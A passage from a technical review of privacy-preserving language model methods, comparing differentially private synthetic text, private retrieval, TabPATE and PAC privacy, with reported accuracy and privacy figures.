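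Real batches have to be much larger than three. With 500 prompts, c = 10 and τ = 1, the factor per token is only 1.04. For δ = 10⁻⁵, the paper's theorem gives an epsilon of about 3.2 for 1,000 tokens. Each text belongs to only one batch, so 50,000 texts split into 100 batches could produce 100,000 tokens at the same epsilon.

A smaller c gives stronger privacy but leaves too much probability for unsuitable tokens. For example, with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a temperature of 1, if every prompt strongly favours the same token, the method picks it 99.99% of the time when c is 10 but only 31% of the time when c is 5, because the small probabilities of all the other tokens add up.

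Amin and colleagues save privacy budget by also running a public prompt that contains no private text. If its probabilities are close to the batch's average, the method takes the next token from the public prompt. The comparison includes noise and uses the sparse vector technique described earlier, so the privacy loss depends only on the number of private tokens, not public ones. In highly structured records, where the public prompt can often predict punctuation and field names, as few as 20% of tokens had to be private.

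The method used Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google model, to generate thousands of synthetic examples, whereas earlier methods of this kind had produced fewer than ten at reasonable epsilons. Models that learned from these examples were more accurate than those that used an earlier method's output. The epsilon is a worst-case guarantee, unlike the PromptPATE and SubMix figures, but it covers single texts rather than everything one person wrote.

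### Retrieval and longer answers

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a database for relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. If the documents are medical records, the answers can reveal their contents. Adding noise to each answer helps protect the records, but the privacy loss increases with every question.

In *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025) replaced the private database with a synthetic one. A language model picks keywords for each document, and a noisy count identifies the most common ones. The method groups documents that share a keyword and uses noise again to help remove unrelated documents. It then writes one synthetic text per group by combining clipped scores, much as Amin and colleagues do. The chatbot can search the synthetic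 texts any number of times without further privacy loss.

Grouping similar documents preserves more detail than mixing unrelated ones, but a document can belong to several groups, which increases its privacy loss. Small groups tend to produce nearly random text, so a language model filters out texts that seem useless for the task. Mori and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier private retrieval systems in most of their tests on three datasets. The resulting database can keep facts that many documents share, such as a drug's common side effects, but differential privacy prevents it from reliably reproducing a detail found in only one document.

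In *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning*, Joo, Koh and Jung (2025) studied questions that need answers several sentences long. For each medical question, they ran GPT-3.5 with 100 prompts that each contained four private examples and 100 that each contained four public ones. They grouped answers with similar meanings and added noise to the groups' centres and sizes. Among the answers produced with public examples, they took the one nearest the centre of each of the largest groups, and GPT-3.5 used these to write the final reply. The private examples therefore influence the reply only by helping to choose among answers produced with public examples.

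At strict privacy, the private method had only a small benefit over a single prompt with four public examples from a different medical website, which needs no private data. At an epsilon of 1, the private method did better on two of four quality measures and worse on the other two. An AI judge gave it 2.82 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for the public prompt. At an epsilon of 8, it did better on three measures and scored 3.11. Without noise, it scored 3.24.

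### Making up queries for tables

TabPATE, the version of PATE for small tables described earlier, needs no public examples because it generates records from each column's range of values. This works because these tables have few columns with limited values, but it is less suited to text because random words would rarely form a useful passage.

When TabPFN, the model that TabPATE uses, had no privacy protection, an attacker who saw only its predicted probabilities detected 9.9% of its examples at a 1% false-alarm rate. An attacker who could also add bad examples detected 75.4%. On a set of German credit records, TabPATE reduced the first attack's success to near that of random guessing at epsilons of both 1 and 10.

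Wahdany and colleagues also tested TabPATE on predicting numbers, such as house prices. For these tasks, it averages the teachers' predictions with Gaussian noise instead of taking a vote. Always predicting the average value gives an error of about 1 on the measure they used. The mean error over eight datasets was 0.81 for TabPATE and 0.61 for PromptPATE with real unlabelled records, both at an epsilon of 10, and 0.41 without privacy.

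Random records may be too unlike real ones for predicting numbers. Using part of the privacy budget to estimate how common each value is in each column reduced TabPATE's error to 0.76. Invented records are therefore a better substitute for public data in classification than in predicting numbers.

### PAC privacy

Two papers from 2026 reduce the cost of repeated answers by using a different guarantee, called PAC privacy. It assumes that the private training set was drawn at random from a known set of possibilities, and limits how much the answers help an attacker guess which one was drawn. If p₀ is the attacker's best chance of success beforehand and p is the chance after seeing the answers, then

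p × log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ I,

where I is the mutual information, the average amount that the answers reveal about the training set.

Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, create 128 overlapping subsets from a pool of records, with each record in exactly 64 of them. They train a model on each subset and secretly choose one model to answer queries. The attacker may know the whole pool and all 128 models, but not which model was chosen. Before seeing any answers, the attacker has a 50% chance of guessing whether a given record was in the chosen subset.

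For each query, the system adds noise to the chosen model's answer based on how much all 128 models' answers vary and how much information each query is allowed to reveal. If all the models agree, it adds no noise, because the answer cannot reveal which model was chosen. The system also tracks what an attacker could have learned from earlier answers, so the total information revealed grows only in proportion to the number of queries.

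At the strictest setting, the limit is 2⁻³² units of information per query. Suppose 127 models answer "tumour" and one answers "no tumour". The chosen model's vote counts as 1, while the noise on each label has a standard deviation of about 4,100, so a single dissenting model makes the choice between the two answers roughly random. When all the models agree, the system returns their exact answer. Otherwise, it picks roughly at random among the answers that at least one model gave.

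This still works well when most answers are unanimous. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.8% at the strictest setting, compared with 95.8% without noise and 97.4% for a model trained on the whole pool. After a million queries, an attacker could guess whether a record was in the chosen subset with at most 51.08% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and fewer examples of each, accuracy fell from 77.8% without noise to 56.1%.

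Zhu and colleagues also used 210,000 private answers to label public images and train a student, keeping only the labels that passed a statistical test for reliability. The student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.9%, higher than that of the noisy answers it learned from.

### Why the epsilons cannot be compared

Zhu and colleagues describe the 51.08% limit as matching differential privacy with an epsilon of 0.04, but the two guarantees match only in the limit they give on this attack. They acknowledge that differential privacy is stronger. An epsilon of 0.04 obtained this way therefore doesn't measure the same protection as the epsilons for PATE or DP-SGD.

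Unlike differential privacy, PAC privacy limits only the average information leakage. A system that published the exact training subset once in 21,000 runs, and nothing otherwise, would stay within the information limit for those million queries. Differential privacy with an epsilon of 0.04 and a delta of 10⁻⁵ would forbid it. Zhu and colleagues' system doesn't do this, but their guarantee alone would allow it.

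PAC privacy as used here also hides only which half of the pool trained the chosen model, not who is in the pool. If everyone in the pool has the same disease, the guarantee doesn't protect the fact that they have it. Suppose all 128 models answer "tumour" for some scan when Alice's record is not in the pool, and adding her record makes one of them answer "no tumour". The system then goes from never answering "no tumour" to doing so about half the time. Differential privacy would allow this change only with a delta of about one half, whatever the epsilon.

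### Do 128 language models agree?

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani applied PAC privacy to text. They trained a small set of added weights for GPT-2 on each of 128 overlapping subsets of about 2,000 Wikipedia articles. For every token, each resulting model votes for one of the 200 tokens with the highest probability under the public GPT-2.

All 128 models cast the same vote at 83.4% of the 65,053 positions tested. Any two of these models shared about half their articles, and all of them started from GPT-2, which can predict many tokens without private data, so teachers trained on disjoint data might agree less often.

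Training on the private articles improved next-token accuracy only a little. The public GPT-2 predicted 38.2% of tokens correctly, and a model trained on all the articles predicted 43.9%. The private system reached 42.4% at the strictest setting, achieving 74% of that gain. Noise did little harm where the models disagreed, because in 70% of those cases none of them had voted for the correct token.

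GPT-2 repeats itself if it always chooses the most likely token, but if each model sampled independently, the models would pick different tokens by chance. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani solve this by drawing a random number for each possible token and adding it to that token's score in every model. Models with similar probabilities then usually pick the same token, even when several would be suitable. The generated text was about as varied as human writing.

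They also compared their system with their own version of PMixED, with both set to the same limit on membership inference. Their system kept 98% of the accuracy gain it had without noise, whether planned for a hundred tokens or a million. PMixED kept at most 56% for a hundred tokens and 1% to 3% for a million. PMixED also provides differential privacy, so this comparison does not show that PAC privacy is better at equal protection. The small collection of articles also put PMixED at a disadvantage, since it had at most 32 models here instead of its usual 80.

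Another experiment shows that PAC privacy can still let a system reveal a secret. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani planted a secret in the data and made every model whose subset contained it repeat it when prompted. At a limit of 2⁻¹⁶ units of information per token, an attacker could not tell whether the chosen model's subset contained the secret. But the system still revealed the secret about half the time, whichever model it had chosen. Differential privacy at a small epsilon would prevent this, because a secret found in only one record would have to be almost as unlikely to appear as if that record were not in the pool. However, the experiment forced the models to memorise the secret. In ordinary training, no model voted for a planted secret, even when the secret appeared 64 times.
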